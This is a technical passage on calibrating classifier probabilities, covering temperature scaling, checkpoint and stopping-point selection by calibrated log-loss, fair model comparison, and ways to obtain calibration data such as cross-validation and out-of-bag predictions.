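Wrong labels in the training data make the choice of checkpoint matter more. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 images with labels from human annotators, of which up to about 40% were wrong. With the least accurate labels, the best temperature rose during training. They attribute this to the network memorising wrong labels, which makes it confidently wrong on similar test images while it is still learning from the correct labels.

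Another experiment combined temperature scaling with weight averaging, which averages the network's weights over all epochs so far. The last epoch was chosen using validation results from either before or after both steps. With about 17% of labels wrong, using the results from after both steps lowered test log-loss from 0.968 to 0.907 and test error from 27.1% to 24.8%. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, test log-loss was about the same either way (0.269 and 0.270). These figures don't separate the effects of the two steps, so weight averaging may account for much of the gain.

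In some of their curves, log-loss after temperature scaling fell, rose and fell again, although the raw log-loss did not fall a second time. A program that stops training as soon as the loss rises could miss the better minimum, so it is safer to finish the planned training and choose among the saved checkpoints.

### Results on boosted trees and tabular data

In boosting, the stopping point is the number of rounds of trees to keep. Berta and colleagues tested XGBoost and two types of neural network on 196 tabular datasets. They tried 30 random settings for each model and used the same validation set to choose the settings and the stopping point and to fit the temperature.

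Choosing the stopping point by log-loss measured after temperature scaling lowered test log-loss on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, and it often improved accuracy. Choosing by raw log-loss stopped training earliest on average. Choosing by accuracy often gave poor log-loss, even after temperature scaling.

The advantage became clear only at about 10,000 examples, which left 1,600 for validation. Results on smaller datasets were too noisy to show which rule was better. The lowest of many validation losses is partly luck, especially when the validation set is small. For such cases, Berta and colleagues suggest cross-validation, averaging several models, or corrections with stronger penalties.

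### Comparing different models by log-loss

The same reasoning applies to models with different designs. One may have a lower log-loss than another because it is better at telling the classes apart, or only because it has a better temperature. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) therefore argued in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that log-losses are comparable only when each model is at its own best temperature.

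Their clearest example comes from groups of ResNet-50s on ImageNet whose predictions are averaged. They tested whether also averaging over altered copies of each test image, such as different crops, helps. This extra averaging made log-loss worse without temperature scaling but better with it. Someone comparing only raw log-losses would therefore have rejected a useful technique because of an error that can be corrected by fitting one number, the temperature.

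Temperature scaling also shrank the apparent advantage of several Bayesian methods over ordinary networks. Across models, the correlation between log-likelihood (the negative of the log-loss) and accuracy rose from at least 0.86 to at least 0.95.

Raw log-loss is still the right measure for someone who will use the models without recalibrating them. Comparing log-loss after temperature scaling does not completely isolate refinement error, because a single temperature may leave more calibration error in one model than in another.

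To avoid training on fewer images, Ashukha and colleagues split the test set at random into halves, fitted the temperature on each half and measured log-loss on the other. They averaged the results over five such splits. This suits a comparison of published models because most of them used the full training set, and models trained on fewer images would be at a disadvantage.

### What the held-out images cost

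Setting aside 5,000 of CIFAR's 50,000 training images leaves 10% fewer for training. If the user already needs a validation set for early stopping, temperature scaling can use the same images, so no more have to be set aside. Temperature scaling also needs few images. In the earlier example, redrawing 1,000 calibration images typically changed the confidence by only one percentage point. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) likewise found about 1,000 examples sufficient on two-class problems. One-versus-rest methods need far more when there are many classes, so the number of images withheld from training depends on the correction method.

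Fitting the correction on the training data would avoid the need for held-out data, but it usually works badly. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana point out that boosting can rank every negative training example below every positive one. Isotonic regression fitted to those scores then outputs only 0 or 1. The 2014 paper reused its training data and reported no overfitting, but that result is unlikely to hold for models that fit their training data perfectly.

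*A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023) measured the trade-off between training on more data and holding some out for recalibration, using networks that predict a distribution over a number instead of a class. One group of networks trained on 80% of the data and reused it for recalibration, while the other trained on 65% and used held-out examples. The second group was significantly better calibrated.

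Cross-validation lets every example be used both to train the model and to fit the correction. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana split the data into three parts, trained on two and predicted the third, rotating until every example had a prediction from a model that had not seen it. They fitted one correction to all these predictions. The user can then train a final model on all the data and apply the correction to its predictions.

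*Spline-Based Probability Calibration* (2018) tried this on CIFAR-10 with the data split into five parts. Each temporary network saw only 80% of the data, so its scores differed somewhat from the final network's, but the paper found the difference too small to undermine the correction. The main drawback is that training takes about five times as long.

*Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) compared the options for a two-stage correction whose first stage is a flexible tree-based model, with only 200 labelled calibration examples for both stages. The results are averages over 20 seeds.

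| Use of the 200 examples | Log-loss | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 for both stages | 1.388 | 64.9% | 33.2% |
| Half for each stage | 0.620 | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.595 | 70.2% | 7.6% |

Keeping the stages' data separate brought most of the improvement, and cross-validation added a smaller gain. The experiment tests how to divide calibration data, so it doesn't measure what a network loses by training on fewer images.

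**Out-of-bag predictions**, which use only the trees not trained on a given example, give a random forest the same benefit without any extra training. In the comparison described earlier, Shaker and Hüllermeier found them significantly better than a separate calibration set for almost every correction they tried. Only about 37% of the trees contribute to each prediction, so it is noisier than the full forest's. This may be a weakness, because the correction is fitted to slightly different scores from those it will later adjust.

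In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) studied groups of networks whose probabilities are averaged. Averaging lowers confidence when the networks disagree, so calibrating each one separately can leave the average underconfident. It is better to fit the temperature and choose the stopping point for the average, but this requires validation data that none of the averaged networks trained on. As a compromise, they gave each network a different but partly overlapping validation set, which leaves more data for training and still allows some joint validation. On image, text, graph and tabular tasks, choosing both jointly generally matched or beat choosing them for each network, though the gains varied widely.

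A user with a single network can also choose the number of epochs with a validation set and then retrain on all the images, but this leaves no unseen images for fitting the new network's temperature. Reusing the old temperature is an approximation, because the best value varies between networks trained with the same recipe, and adding training data may shift it further.
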